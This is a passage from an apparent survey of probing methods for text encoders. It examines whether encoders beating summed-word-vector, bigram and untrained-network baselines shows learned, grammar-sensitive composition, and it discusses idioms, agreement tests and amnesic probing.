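Even a close fit to a plain sum leaves room for information about structure. In the earlier example, the vectors of "dog", "bites" and "man" add up to (3, 4, 2). Suppose that all word vectors have a fourth number, which is always 0, and that an encoder uses it to record who does the biting:

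| Sentence | Sum of the words | Encoder's vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | (3, 4, 2, 0) | (3, 4, 2, 1.77) |
| Man bites dog | (3, 4, 2, 0) | (3, 4, 2, −1.77) |

The length of the sum is √(9 + 16 + 4) = 5.39, and that of each encoder vector is √(29 + 1.77²) = 5.67. The cosine between the sum and either encoder vector is therefore

29 / (5.39 × 5.67) = 0.95

A probe on the sum gets half of the answers right, while a probe that uses only the sign of the fourth number gets them all. The baseline gap is therefore 50 points, the largest possible on a balanced task with two answers, even though the sum has a cosine of 0.95 with each vector. If the fourth number were random noise instead, the cosine would be just as high but the gap would be zero.

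If the cosine between a phrase vector and the sum of its word vectors is c, a share 1 − c² of the phrase vector's squared length lies outside the direction of the sum. At a cosine of 0.95, this share is just under 10%, which is enough to encode many distinctions in a vector with thousands of dimensions.

Real encoders also give little weight to important changes in meaning. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one with "may be available" and the other with "may very well be available". Their cosine in SONAR, a sentence encoder, is 0.96, and 0.98 after one of them is negated. Denning and colleagues found that "the lawyer saved the author" was closer to "the author saved the lawyer", which swaps the roles, than to "the attorney rescued the writer", which keeps them. They also found little trace of the roles in any subset of the hidden units,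 so a remainder as tidy as the fourth number is possible but does not describe those models.

*Everyone Was Right* (2026) measures a similar remainder in the vectors of single words. It splits each vector into additive parts and an interaction, which is what the sum of those parts leaves out. For both part of speech and grammatical role, the interaction is below 0.01 at layer 0 and rises to between 0.05 and 0.24, depending on the model. So the share that a sum misses grows as the model incorporates context.

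### Predicting a phrase from its two halves

Liu and Neubig (2022), in *Are Representations Built from the Ground Up?*, tested how well an encoder's phrase vectors can be rebuilt for phrases of any length. They took 823,000 phrases from the Penn Treebank, a collection of English texts with their grammatical trees, and used the trees to divide each phrase in two. "Green eggs and ham", for example, becomes "green eggs" and "and ham". They ran the phrase and both halves separately through BERT, RoBERTa, DeBERTa and GPT-2, and tried to predict the phrase's vector from the vectors of the halves, a and b:

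| Predictor | Predicted phrase vector |
|---|---|
| Addition | a + b |
| One part alone | a, or b |
| Weighted sum | α₁a + α₂b |
| Affine map | α₁a + α₂b + β |
| Small network | The output of a three-layer neural network |

The weights α₁ and α₂ are single numbers, β is a vector, and all three are the same for every phrase. Liu and Neubig call these predictors probes, although they predict a whole vector instead of a property.

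The score is the cosine between the predicted and the actual vector. Almost every predictor scores well, because these models' vectors lie in a narrow cone, so even unrelated phrases have a high cosine. To correct for this, Liu and Neubig divided each predictor's average distance from the right vector by its average distance from the vector of a random phrase. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are, on average, no closer to the right vector than to a random phrase's vector. They also varied the amount of training data from 0.005% to 100%, to favour predictors that need few examples.

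The affine map did best in most cases, ahead of the neural network, which could have learned a more complicated rule. Liu and Neubig conclude that phrase vectors have a fairly predictable affine structure. This is limited evidence for a bag of words, because the map can depend on word order. In BERT, the weights were 12 for the left half and 20 for the right, so exchanging the halves changes the prediction. A weighted sum can therefore distinguish "law school" from "school law", but only by position, since it applies the same weights to an adjective and its noun as to a verb and its object.

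The vectors for the two halves are also outputs of the encoder. The vector for "green eggs" already contains whatever the encoder did to combine "green" with "eggs", so a good fit between the halves and the full phrase doesn't mean that static vectors for the four words would be enough.

When Liu and Neubig used the average of all token vectors as the phrase vector, longer phrases fitted better. If context changed the token vectors only a little, this result would follow mostly from the averaging, because the average over a whole phrase would then be close to a weighted average of the averages over its two parts. When they used the summary token's vector instead, there was no consistent trend with length.

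### Addition in newer embedding models

Nagar, Rawal and colleagues (2025), in *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?*, asked the same question about commercial models that produce embeddings for search. They predicted the vectors of 8,956 English compounds, such as "bookstore" and "hamstring", from the vectors of each compound's two words.

Besides addition, they tried ridge regression, which learns a linear map from the two word vectors to the compound's vector, with a penalty on large weights. Unlike Liu and Neubig's affine map, it lets every number in the output depend on every number in both word vectors. To see whether a cosine was high for a given model, they compared the distribution of cosines with that of 1,000 random pairs of compounds. The separation in the table is 0 if the two distributions are the same and 1 if they don't overlap.

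| Encoder | Cosine, addition | Cosine, ridge | Separation, addition | Separation, ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.852 | 0.922 | 0.824 | 0.829 |
| Mistral | 0.854 | 0.914 | 0.829 | 0.831 |
| OpenAI Large | 0.609 | 0.767 | 0.819 | 0.830 |
| BERT | 0.891 | 0.932 | 0.289 | 0.501 |

Averaged over the three newer models, the cosine is 0.772 for addition and 0.868 for ridge regression. By squared length, a cosine of 0.772 leaves 40% of the vector unexplained, and one of 0.868 leaves 25%. For OpenAI's model, addition leaves more than 60%. Nagar and colleagues describe addition as almost as good as ridge regression, which is true by the separation measure. That measure is an easy test, because "book" plus "store" only has to be closer to "bookstore" than "hamstring" is to "turtleneck".

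Giving the two words different weights hardly improved on plain addition, so position contributed little to the fit. Multiplying the vectors number by number had worked well for Mitchell and Lapata, whose count vectors had no negative numbers, but it gave cosines near zero in the newer models. Modern embeddings contain negative numbers, and where both words have one, the product is positive, which changes the vector's direction.

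BERT is the exception. It has the highest cosine for addition, but the narrow cone explains much of that, and its predictions are hard to tell from random pairs. Nagar and colleagues offer several explanations, including BERT's training on masked words, its smaller size and the way it splits compounds into fragments. A simpler explanation may be that they used BERT's summary token without further training, while the other three models are products built to give similar texts similar vectors. The comparison can't separate these causes.

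In a second experiment, they combined 12 colours with 25 nouns and compared the vector of each phrase, such as "red ball", with several alternatives. For the Google and Mistral models, the order from most to least similar was roughly:

1. "red-colored ball"
2. the sum of "red" and "ball"
3. "ball is red-colored" and "color of ball is red"
4. "red" alone and "ball" alone
5. "color of door is green"

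For OpenAI's model, the sum was no longer clearly ahead of the two longer paraphrases. The sum still beats either word alone, which is good evidence that both words contribute. But a colour and an object can reasonably combine in only one way, so the sum loses no information by ignoring structure. The same test would be much more informative with a phrase like "dog bites man", where word order changes the meaning.

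Nagar and colleagues also made up 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough" and "hemnut". In Mistral's model, addition fitted these slightly better than real compounds, at 0.862 against 0.854. They infer that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data, which doesn't follow, because the models had learned "zoo" and "dough" from data and the experiment had no untrained encoder. A made-up word also has no established meaning, so the model has little information about it beyond its parts.

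### Unseen combinations and untrained encoders

Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025) did include an untrained encoder in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*. They estimated one vector for each of 47 concepts, rather than adding word vectors, using 2,458 sentences from conversations with digital assistants. For example, a request for an adventure movie at a cinema in Newark has the concepts location, theatre name and genre. Guo and colleagues averaged the sentence vectors for each of the 90 combinations of concepts in the sentences.

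They then left out one combination at a time, found the concept vectors whose sums best fitted the others, and added up the vectors for the missing combination's concepts. For comparison, they repeated this with shuffled concept labels.

| Encoder | Cosine | Cosine, shuffled | Right combination among the nearest five | The same, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SBERT | 0.776 | 0.487 | 59% | 4% |
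| OpenAI Small | 0.775 | 0.494 | 57% | 4% |
| Llama 2 | 0.936 | 0.815 | 52% | 5% |

The sums clearly work for combinations they were not fitted on, but they fail in over 40% of cases. Guo and colleagues suggest that some failures involve combinations whose meaning is not the sum of their parts, and that others reflect imperfect labels, since a theatre's name can reveal its location.

Llama 2 has the highest cosine but the fewest correct matches, which is another reason to distrust raw cosines. The results across SBERT's layers are a further reason. From the fifth layer to the last, the cosine falls from 0.94 to 0.78, which Guo and colleagues interpret as a decline in compositionality. But the cosine for shuffled labels falls even more, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between real and shuffled labels more than doubles. The share of correct matches falls only from 62% to 59%.

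For BERT with random weights, the cosine was almost the same with the real labels (0.9884) as with shuffled ones (0.9882). In Guo and colleagues' matching test, the right combination was among the nearest five in 44% of cases before any training and 48% after two million steps, compared with about 6% for random guessing. This is evidence against their conclusion that additive structure emerges in training. Sentences with the same concepts share many words, and an untrained network passes on enough information about those words for sums to work. An additive fit therefore doesn't need learned composition, at least on this task, where the concepts have no roles to confuse.

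### Idioms, compounds and shifted meanings

Idioms can test whether a close fit means that the encoder has learned when to add word vectors. If it has, its vector for "population growth" should be close to the sum of its vectors for "population" and "growth", but its vector for "gravy train" should not be close to the sum for "gravy" and "train".

Liu and Neubig collected idioms and matched each with ordinary phrases of the same grammatical form and similar frequency, such as "devil's advocate" with "baker's town". Three people rated 1,001 phrases for how far the meaning follows from the parts. These ratings correlated weakly with the fit of the best predictor, from −0.05 to 0.19. Using the fit to tell an idiom from its match worked at most 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

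They also asked which part of each phrase contributed more to its meaning. The encoders' phrase vectors were closer to that part in only 44% to 53% of cases. RoBERTa, for example, placed "noble gas" nearer to "noble" than to "gas". How well a phrase's vector can be predicted from its parts therefore has little to do with whether its meaning can be.

Newer embedding models do somewhat better than BERT. For the compounds of Nagar and colleagues, the correlation between how well a sum fits and how predictable people rated the meaning was 0.28 for Google, 0.23 for OpenAI and 0.22 for Mistral, compared with −0.11 for BERT. *The 'aftermath' of compounds* (Joshi, 2025) found that BERT matched human ratings of compounds better than GloVe did, but both correlations were low, at 0.23 for BERT and 0.10 for GloVe. Sums therefore fit transparent compounds a little better, but a good fit is weak evidence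 that a particular compound is transparent.

A phrase vector can contain information about a shift in meaning even if its distance from the sum of its word vectors doesn't reveal it. Shwartz and Dagan tested for such information in 2019 by training classifiers on six tasks. The table gives the percentage accuracy on the five tasks for which they measured human performance.

| Question | Majority | Static vectors | Contextual vectors | People |
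|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do the verb and preposition form a unit, as in "take on"? | 23.6 | 60.5 | 90.0 | 93.8 |
| Does the noun supply the action, as in "make a decision"? | 43.7 | 74.6 | 82.5 | 83.8 |
| Is the word literal, unlike "flea" in "flea market"? | 72.5 | 80.4 | 91.3 | 91.0 |
| Does a paraphrase explain the compound? | 50.0 | 51.2 | 54.3 | 77.8 |
| Does the adjective describe this attribute? | 50.0 | 53.8 | 65.1 | 86.4 |

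The classifiers on static vectors could include an LSTM or an attention layer trained on the task, so they are stronger than a summed-embedding baseline. On the first three tasks, which concern shifts in meaning, contextual vectors still outperformed static ones by 8 to 30 points and came close to human performance.

Detecting that a word's meaning has shifted is easier than representing the new meaning. Shwartz and Dagan asked the models for substitutes. For the "trip" in "guilt trip", BERT proposed "reaction" and "feeling", which are reasonable. For the "diamond" in "diamond wedding", the sixtieth anniversary, the closest substitute from any model was "10th". Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how a transformer processes idioms. Some attention heads were often active across different idioms, and earlier processing made the words of an idiom attend to each other more strongly,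 an interaction between particular words that a plain sum leaves out.

The last two tasks test meaning that isn't explicit in either word. Olive oil comes from olives, but baby oil is for babies, and "hot" refers to temperature in "hot tea" but to emotion in "hot argument". Contextual vectors scored more than 20 points below people on these tasks. On the attribute task, a classifier given only the proposed paraphrase, without the phrase or its sentence, scored 59.4%. The full model scored 65.1%, which is not reliably higher with 106 test examples, so the phrase vector may have contributed very little.

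*Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (2026) reports better results for newer models. Linear probes predicted whether one statement with an adjective and a noun follows from another, and they consistently beat a random baseline, usually by the largest margin in the middle layers. But a random baseline doesn't control for word content, so a probe could do well by learning which adjectives tend to negate the noun, as in "fake gun" or "former president".

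## From a gap to a claim of learned composition: the argument premise by premise

When an encoder beats the summed-embedding baseline at predicting some property of sentences, it is tempting to conclude that the model has learned structure-sensitive composition. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The baseline captures everything that the words alone offer.
2. The encoder's surplus over the baseline comes from combining words.
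3. The encoder learned this way of combining them.
4. The combination follows grammatical structure, not only local word order.
5. The model uses the resulting information.

Any of these can fail while the others hold. For example, an encoder can combine words without using grammar, and a network can be sensitive to word order before any training.

### What the words alone offer

The best support for premise 1 is that a sum of word vectors preserves most of the information about which words a sentence contains, along with features that the words share. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, a classifier on weighted word counts identified a sentence's top constituents 41.9% of the time, compared with 68.1% for a probe on averaged word vectors. They suggest that features such as part of speech provide clues to the structure. For example, a question like "How long before you leave us again?"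 contains a question word, and such questions often have an auxiliary verb.

But the words can offer more information than the sum does. When the task was to identify which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, word counts scored 97.8% and averaged vectors 91.6%. The baseline may also have poorer word vectors than the encoder, fewer dimensions, or a probe that can't make full use of it.

The choice of word vectors for the baseline affects the size of the gap. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) probed four encoders on tasks such as identifying parts of speech and semantic roles, and compared each with its own static vectors. ELMo's static vectors, which it builds from the letters of each word, scored 5.4 points higher on average than GloVe vectors. Anyone who compared ELMo with GloVe would wrongly credit those points to ELMo's use of context.

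*No Training Required* shows how vector size affects probing scores. Wieting and Kiela multiplied each 300-dimensional word vector by a random matrix to get 4,096 dimensions, then combined the words of a sentence by taking either the average or the largest value in each dimension. This baseline ignores word order, and it scored at chance on detecting swapped adjacent words. Yet on top constituents it scored 71.3%, compared with 62.7% for the 300-dimensional vectors. InferSent, which also has 4,096 dimensions, scored 78.2%, so it led the smaller baseline by 15.5 points but the larger one by only 6.9.

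In principle, averaging can't explain this improvement, because a linear probe could build the same multiplication into its weights. Taking the largest value instead keeps a separate maximum for each of the 4,096 random mixtures of features, so the probe can detect a word with a particular mixture however many other words the sentence contains.

On some tasks, a stronger probe also helps the baseline more than the encoder. When Conneau and colleagues replaced a linear probe with a neural network, accuracy on top constituents rose from 63.1% to 68.1% for the baseline of averaged vectors, but only from 80.5% to 81.9% for the translation encoder. On tree depth, the encoder gained more, by 6.0 points against 4.8. *The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* (2021) reports that linear probes on contextual vectors generally perform slightly worse than neural ones.

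Researchers can strengthen the baseline by taking its static vectors from the encoder itself, matching its size to the encoder's, and trying stronger probes until it stops improving. If a gap remains, the words alone probably don't explain it, though an untried probe might still close it. A lexically balanced task removes that doubt, because its words alone don't help predict the label.

### Combination without grammar

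If the baseline does capture what the words offer, combining words is the most obvious source of the surplus, but there may be others. Wieting and Kiela describe a surplus that came from a detail of the code. Encoders process sentences in batches and pad the shorter ones with zeros. InferSent represents a sentence by the largest value in each dimension across its words, and the original code included the padding zeros when it took this maximum. If all of a padded sentence's own values in a dimension were negative, the maximum was therefore zero.

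The way the code grouped sentences into batches determined which ones this affected, and the grouping was related to the labels. In a dataset of product reviews, it affected 59% of the sentences. Of those, 82% were positive, compared with 64% of all the reviews, so a classifier could use the zeros to help predict the label. InferSent scored 86.3% on this dataset with the original code and 83.4% with the zeros left out. With the zeros left out, it led the best random encoder by 3.4 points, hardly more than the 2.9 points it had lost.

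A surplus that comes from combining words may still involve no grammar. An encoder could give "bank" one vector if the sentence contains "loan" and another if it contains "river", then add up the vectors of all the words. A linear probe on static vectors has to give "bank" the same score in both sentences, while a probe on this encoder can score the two senses differently, so the encoder can beat the baseline by combining words. But it returns the same vector for every ordering of the same words, so it can't distinguish "dog bites man" from "man bites dog".

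This matters especially when the probe reads the vector of a single word or phrase, as in Tenney and colleagues' experiments. Their baseline for "Disney" contains nothing about the rest of the sentence, but the encoder's vector for "Disney" can contain information about the other words, with or without their order, and all of that information counts towards the gap. A fairer baseline for premise 2 would join the word's static vector to the sum of the static vectors of the surrounding words.

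Researchers can also shuffle the words in each sentence before encoding it. If the surplus remains, the encoder doesn't need grammar to produce it. Its disappearance would be harder to interpret, since the encoder may have needed the original word order or may process scrambled text badly.

### Scores before training

Testing premise 3 requires an untrained encoder as a control. An untrained encoder often beats the bag-of-words baseline too, because a recurrent network processes early and late words differently whatever its weights are.

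A simplified network shows why. At each word, it halves its current vector and adds the vector of the new word. With the earlier vectors for "dog" (2, 0, 1), "bites" (0, 3, 1) and "man" (1, 1, 0), the final vectors are:

| Sentence | Calculation | Final vector |
|---|---|---|
| Dog bites man | man + ½ bites + ¼ dog | (1.5, 2.5, 0.75) |
| Man bites dog | dog + ½ bites + ¼ man | (2.25, 1.75, 1.5) |

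These vectors differ even though the plain sums are equal and the network has learned nothing. A real random network multiplies by a random matrix instead of ½ and adds nonlinear steps, but the effect is similar.

Conneau and colleagues compared trained and untrained encoders that both used trained fastText word vectors. One task was to detect whether a word had been replaced. In half of the sentences, they had replaced a noun or verb with another, such as "ploy" with "spoonful", choosing the new word so that the frequencies of adjacent word pairs would not reveal the change. The table shows accuracy in per cent for a bidirectional LSTM whose sentence vector is either the largest value in each dimension across the words or the last vector.

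| Task | Sentence vector | Averaged words | Untrained | Trained to translate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced word | Largest values | 54.2 | 73.3 | 73.2 |
| Replaced word | Last vector | 54.2 | 51.1 | 52.0 |
| Tree depth | Largest values | 37.1 | 46.2 | 51.7 |
| Tree depth | Last vector | 37.1 | 28.5 | 42.4 |
| Top constituents | Largest values | 68.1 | 71.8 | 81.9 |
| Top constituents | Last vector | 68.1 | 76.3 | 81.6 |

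With the largest values, the untrained encoder already shows the whole gap on replaced words, 9.1 of the 14.6 points on tree depth, and 3.7 of the 13.8 points on top constituents. A researcher who did not probe the untrained encoder would credit all of these points to learning.

The result on replaced words is strange, however, because the replaced word can be anywhere in the sentence, so information about position shouldn't help. Conneau and colleagues inferred that the architecture must have some other useful bias, but they found no clear reason for the untrained model's decisions. The model labelled 83% of the sentences they examined as altered.

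Wieting and Kiela's results suggest that the 73.3% may come from a leak through the padding. They left the padding zeros out, and their random LSTM scored 49.7% on the same task, while the trained InferSent scored only 53.0%. In the study by Conneau and colleagues, most of the encoders that took the largest values scored about 73%, whatever their training, and those that used the last vector scored between 50% and 56%. A leak could produce this pattern, but it remains a suspicion because Wieting and Kiela demonstrated the leak only on other tasks and used different word vectors. The suspicion is still reason enough not to treat the 73.3% as evidence of what an untrained architecture can do.

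The contribution of training also depends on how the encoder produces its sentence vector. On top constituents, 61% of the gap is present before training when the encoder uses the last vector, but only 27% when it uses the largest values. On tree depth, the untrained encoder with the last vector scores 8.6 points below the averaged words. Training adds 13.9 points, of which 8.6 only make up that deficit.

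Other random encoders come close to trained ones. Wieting and Kiela tested echo state networks, random recurrent networks in which the influence of earlier words fades. These detected swapped adjacent words 62.9% of the time, compared with 57.3% for InferSent. Over ten practical tasks, such as classifying sentiment and judging entailment, InferSent beat the best random encoder by only 1.7 points on average, and Skip-Thought scored 0.4 points below that random encoder.

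### How much the probe learns for itself

A high score for an untrained encoder might still reflect the probe's learning more than the encoder's architecture. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, tested this by varying the amount of the probe's training data. They predicted parts of speech and supertags. The 1,327 supertags are detailed categories that largely determine how a word fits into the grammar of its sentence. Their baseline gives each word its most common tag. The table shows accuracy in per cent, using the better of the two LSTM layers.

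| Task | Probe data | Most common tag | Untrained LSTM | Trained language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | All | 89.9 | 93.8 | 96.9 |
| Part of speech | 1% | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
| Supertags | All | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.1 |
| Supertags | 1% | 62.3 | 62.0 | 83.9 |

The untrained LSTM achieves more than half of the language model's gain over the baseline on both tasks when all the data is used. It shows no gain over the baseline with 1% of the data, while the language model still leads the baseline by 13 and 22 points on the two tasks.

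Zhang and Bowman proposed that the probe on the untrained LSTM recovers the neighbouring words and memorises which tags go with which combinations, which takes many examples. In support, they found that probes identified neighbouring words better from untrained LSTMs than from any of the trained ones, even though training made the tags easier to predict.

The best reply to the objection from random encoders is that training may do less to add information than to put it in a form that a probe can learn to use from few examples. A single comparison with a large probe training set would miss most of this effect, which is a reason to report the untrained encoder's score at several sizes of probe data.

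The control works only if the untrained encoder keeps the trained word vectors. Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), in *What does BERT learn about the structure of language?*, randomised all of BERT's weights, including its static vectors. At layer 7, the trained model identified top constituents 84.1% of the time and the random one 44.6%, a gap of 39.5 points. But Conneau and colleagues got 68.1% by averaging fastText vectors, so much of the gap could come from learned information about individual words. When asked which of 1,000 words a sentence contained, random BERT scored about 0.2%, little better than guessing.

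*The Low-Dimensional Linear Geometry of Contextualized Word Representations* also reports considerably lower accuracies for an untrained BERT, which leaves the same ambiguity. Tenney and colleagues avoided this ambiguity in their ELMo experiments by randomising only the weights above the static vectors.

### Pairs of adjacent words

Premise 4 requires more than sensitivity to word order, because an encoder could record which words are next to each other without representing their grammatical relations. But Lee, Camacho Collados and colleagues (2020) prove in *Capturing Word Order in Averaging Based Sentence Embeddings* that the unordered collection of a sentence's adjacent word pairs, or bigrams, determines the whole sentence if no word occurs three times and at most one word occurs twice.

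If no word repeats, a sentence's bigrams determine its word order. "Dog bites man" has the bigrams "dog bites" and "bites man". "Dog" is the only word that never comes second in a pair, so it must come first. The only pair that starts with "dog" gives "bites" as the next word, and the only pair that starts with "bites" gives "man". This method can fail when two words repeat. The sequences "a b a c a c" and "a c a b a c" both start with "a" and have the same five bigrams. Counts of three-word sequences resolve most such cases.

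Turning bigrams into vectors takes some care. If the vector for a pair is the second word minus the first, the sum for the example is

(bites − dog) + (man − bites) = man − dog

and everything between the ends of the sentence cancels out. Lee and colleagues therefore applied a learned nonlinear function to each difference before adding. From the combined sums for single words, pairs and triples, they reconstructed 97.9% of their test sentences exactly. These came from Wikipedia and had up to 25 words. An LSTM trained to reproduce its input reconstructed none of the test sentences exactly.

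So a sum that includes short word sequences can preserve nearly all of a sentence's word order. Since bigrams usually determine the sentence, and therefore its grammar, researchers can't establish premise 4 by showing that an encoder has information the bigrams lack. They can only show that a limited probe does better with the encoder's vectors than with the bigrams.

A linear probe on bigram counts gives each bigram a fixed score and adds up the scores. It can learn that "school recommended" usually means the school is doing the recommending. But it has to give this bigram the same score in "the professor that liked the school recommended the researcher", where the professor is doing the recommending. An encoder that gets both kinds of sentence right is doing something the linear probe can't do with bigrams alone.

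Conneau and colleagues included a bigram baseline, a simple classifier on weighted counts. These are its results in per cent, alongside those of the same classifier on single words and of the translation encoder with the largest values:

| Task | Single words | Bigrams | Translation encoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped adjacent words | 49.5 | 63.8 | 73.7 |
| Top constituents | 41.9 | 53.0 | 81.9 |
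| Swapped clauses | 50.5 | 55.7 | 75.4 |
| Tree depth | 24.1 | 24.6 | 51.7 |

A bigram baseline reduces the encoder's lead from 24.2 points to 9.9 on swapped adjacent words, but makes almost no difference on tree depth. This baseline is weak, though, because it treats every word pair as a separate symbol and can't learn anything about a pair from similar ones. On top constituents, it does worse than averaged word vectors, which have no information about word order.

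Tenney and colleagues used a stronger baseline, with a small convolutional network on top of the static vectors that lets the probe combine each word with one or two neighbours on either side. Any gain over this baseline from the full encoder is more likely to involve words that are farther apart.

### A ladder of baselines

These comparisons can be arranged in a sequence, all using the encoder's own static vectors, the same probe and the same training data.

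| Rung | What the probe receives | What a gain over the lower rungs suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Words | The sum of the static vectors | The words and their stored features predict the label |
| N-grams | Static vectors combined with those of nearby words | Local combinations help |
| Untrained encoder | The output of random layers above the static vectors | The architecture passes on further useful information |
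| Trained encoder | The encoder's normal output | Training makes the property easier to predict |

Tenney and colleagues built all four models in this ordering for ELMo. The middle two, the n-gram baseline and the untrained encoder, are ordered partly for convenience, since the untrained encoder may lose information about neighbouring words that the n-gram baseline keeps. The trained encoder should therefore outperform all three of the others, not only the untrained one.

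Even then, a gain at the top of the ladder doesn't establish premise 4. In training, the encoder could have learned to use the whole sentence to pick the right sense of each word, which would beat a baseline limited to a narrow window of neighbouring words without any grammar. It could also have learned a rule of thumb, such as linking a negation to the next verb. The ladder rules out simpler explanations, but tests with controlled sentences are still needed to find out whether grammar explains the gain.

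### Grammar over longer distances

Subject-verb agreement is a useful test because the noun nearest the verb can differ in number from the subject. In "the keys to the cabinet are on the table", the verb is plural because of "keys", although "cabinet" is nearer. Jawahar and colleagues hid the verb and trained a probe on BERT's vector at its position to predict whether it was singular or plural. They grouped the sentences by how many nouns between the subject and verb differed from the subject in grammatical number.

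| Misleading nouns | Layer 1 | Layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.9 | 95.7 |
| 1 | 40.4 | 75.7 |
| 2 | 23.2 | 58.7 |
| 4 | 20.0 | 45.5 |

With no misleading nouns, the two layers differ by only five points. With one misleading noun, layer 1 is usually wrong, as expected if its vector mainly reflected the nearest noun or whether most nouns were singular or plural. Layer 8 is right three times out of four. This is good evidence that layer 8 represents more than proximity, but the decline to 45.5% suggests that the probe still partly relies on proximity.

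Jawahar and colleagues also approximated BERT's vector for a whole sentence with a sum over its words, each paired with a role. Zhang and McCoy later studied this kind of representation in newer models. At layer 9, the average squared error was 0.0355 when all words had the same role, as in a bag of words. It was 0.0284 when a word's role was its position from the left, and 0.0249 when the role was its place in a grammatical tree. Trees with random shapes gave 0.0338, so using trees doesn't by itself explain the advantage. In the first four layers, grammatical trees did no better than position. Most of the improvement over a bag of words therefore comes from word order, and grammar adds a smaller gain in the later layers.

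Zhang and McCoy show that one can build linear probes for the subject, verb and object directly from such role vectors. So a probe for the subject can succeed on a sum of words with roles. This supports premise 4 only if the roles are grammatical and not just positions in the sentence.

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) tested grammatical links in BERT and the 7-billion-parameter versions of Mistral and Llama 2. Their probe learns a linear map that places words close together if they are close in the sentence's grammatical tree. The probe depended heavily on how far apart the words were in the sentence. When adverbs separated a subject from its verb, as in "the mouse quickly and silently moves", accuracy on that link fell by about 40 percentage points at a distance of three words. The probe also often linked the verb to the nearer noun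 in sentences like the one about the keys.

The predictability of the words made little difference, and the probe still did far better than a baseline that links words by distance alone. Diego-Simón and colleagues therefore don't conclude that the models lack grammar. Most links in the probe's training data connect neighbouring words, so the probe may have learned to favour short links. The models may also store grammar in a form that a linear map distorts, or may not represent it fully. For premise 4, the result means that average accuracy on ordinary sentences is weak evidence even in a large language model, because most links in those sentences are short.

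### Removing and replacing information

A probe shows that someone outside the model can extract a property from its vectors, whereas premise 5 is that the model uses the property. Ravichander and colleagues questioned the inference from extraction to use in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020). They found that models can encode linguistic properties that their training task doesn't require, and that pretrained word vectors account for much of this. A property may therefore be present only because the word vectors already encoded it.

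One test is to remove the property and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues introduced this method in *Amnesic Probing* (2020). They removed properties such as part of speech from BERT's vectors and passed the altered vectors on to the layer that predicts words. If w is the direction along which a linear probe detects the property, the altered version of a vector h is

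h′ = h − ((w·h) / (w·w)) w

The encoder in the earlier example recorded who does the biting in a fourth number, so "dog bites man" was (3, 4, 2, 1.77) and "man bites dog" was (3, 4, 2, −1.77). Removing the component along w = (0, 0, 0, 1) turns both into (3, 4, 2, 0), the plain sum of the words. If the model answered correctly who bit whom before the change but does no better than chance afterwards, it was using the fourth number. If its answers stay the same, it was not relying on that number at this point.

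In a real model, a second probe may still find the property along another direction, so Elazar and colleagues repeated the procedure until linear probes failed. They found that a probe's accuracy did not reliably predict how much removing the property affected the model.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, points out that the method assumes the researcher can remove a property without damaging anything else. Performance may drop because related information was lost, so it helps to compare the drop with the one caused by removing the same number of random directions. If performance doesn't drop, that isn't conclusive either, because the model may have a copy of the property in another vector or in a nonlinear form.

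The removed information must also be what the probe finds beyond the bag-of-words baseline. A probe trained on ordinary sentences may find a direction that mostly indicates which nouns are typically subjects. Removing that direction could hurt the model's performance even if the model had never combined any words. To test whether the model uses composition, researchers should find the direction with a lexically balanced task.

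The survey contrasts removal with activation patching, which swaps vectors between two inputs that differ in the property. In the example, changing the fourth number from 1.77 to −1.77 should make the model answer that the man bit the dog. Removal tests whether the model's answer depends on the information, while patching tests whether changing the information is enough to change the answer. Zhou's 2026 experiments with questions about who loves whom used a similar intervention, which changed the model's answer far more often than random changes did.

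*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) traces a probe's score back to the features inside a language model that feed into it. For toxicity, a small set of features explained a substantial part of the score, and two features in the first layer carried most of that signal. For sentiment, the features most closely correlated with the score were mainly in the first ten or so layers. A probe on a later layer may therefore depend largely on cues that the model picked up in its early layers, where its vectors are still close to those of the individual words. Tracing provides evidence about where the probe's information comes from, but not about whether the model uses it afterwards, so it complements removal and patching but can't replace them.

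### When the gap is zero or negative

The converse inference, that an encoder that fails to beat the baseline doesn't combine words, is no safer. The simplest reason is that the words alone may be enough for the task. In 95.2% of the test sentences that Conneau and colleagues used for tense, the main verb had the same tense as most of the verbs in the sentence. A rule that picks the majority tense would be wrong less than 5% of the time, so even an encoder that always found the main verb could score only slightly higher.

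A negative gap can arise when an encoder represents only what context adds. Hewitt and colleagues give the example of a vector that records a word's part of speech only when it isn't the usual one for that word. In Zhang and Bowman's data, each word's most common tag is right for 89.9% of the words. A vector like this would help only with the other tenth, so it would score far below the baseline even though it contains exactly what context contributes. Conditional probing would detect that contribution, because the probe would also receive the static vector.

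Information can also be present in a form that the probe can't use. Conneau and colleagues trained one encoder to reproduce its input, so its decoder had to get the words from the sentence vector. Yet a probe on that vector correctly identified which of 1,000 words the sentence contained only 17.5% of the time, 74 percentage points less than a probe on averaged word vectors. They suggest that the encoder stores the words in a complex way. If a probe can miss words that are present, it can also miss the relations between them.

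A zero gap for one vector at one layer is also weak evidence about the rest of the model, because the information may be in another layer or component. On the task of detecting swapped adjacent words, BERT's summary token scored 50.3% at the first layer, no better than averaged fastText vectors, but 87.0% at the ninth. Denning and colleagues found semantic roles in some attention heads but hardly at all in the hidden units.

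To argue convincingly that the property is absent, a researcher would need to show that the conditional gain is near zero at every layer, with both linear and nonlinear probes. The researcher should also check that the probes can detect the property when it is present, for instance by adding a weak version of its signal to the vectors. Behaviour also matters, because a model that reliably answers questions about who bit whom when the words alone don't reveal the answer must combine the words somewhere, even if the probes don't detect it.

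## Word-only baselines for probes on large language models

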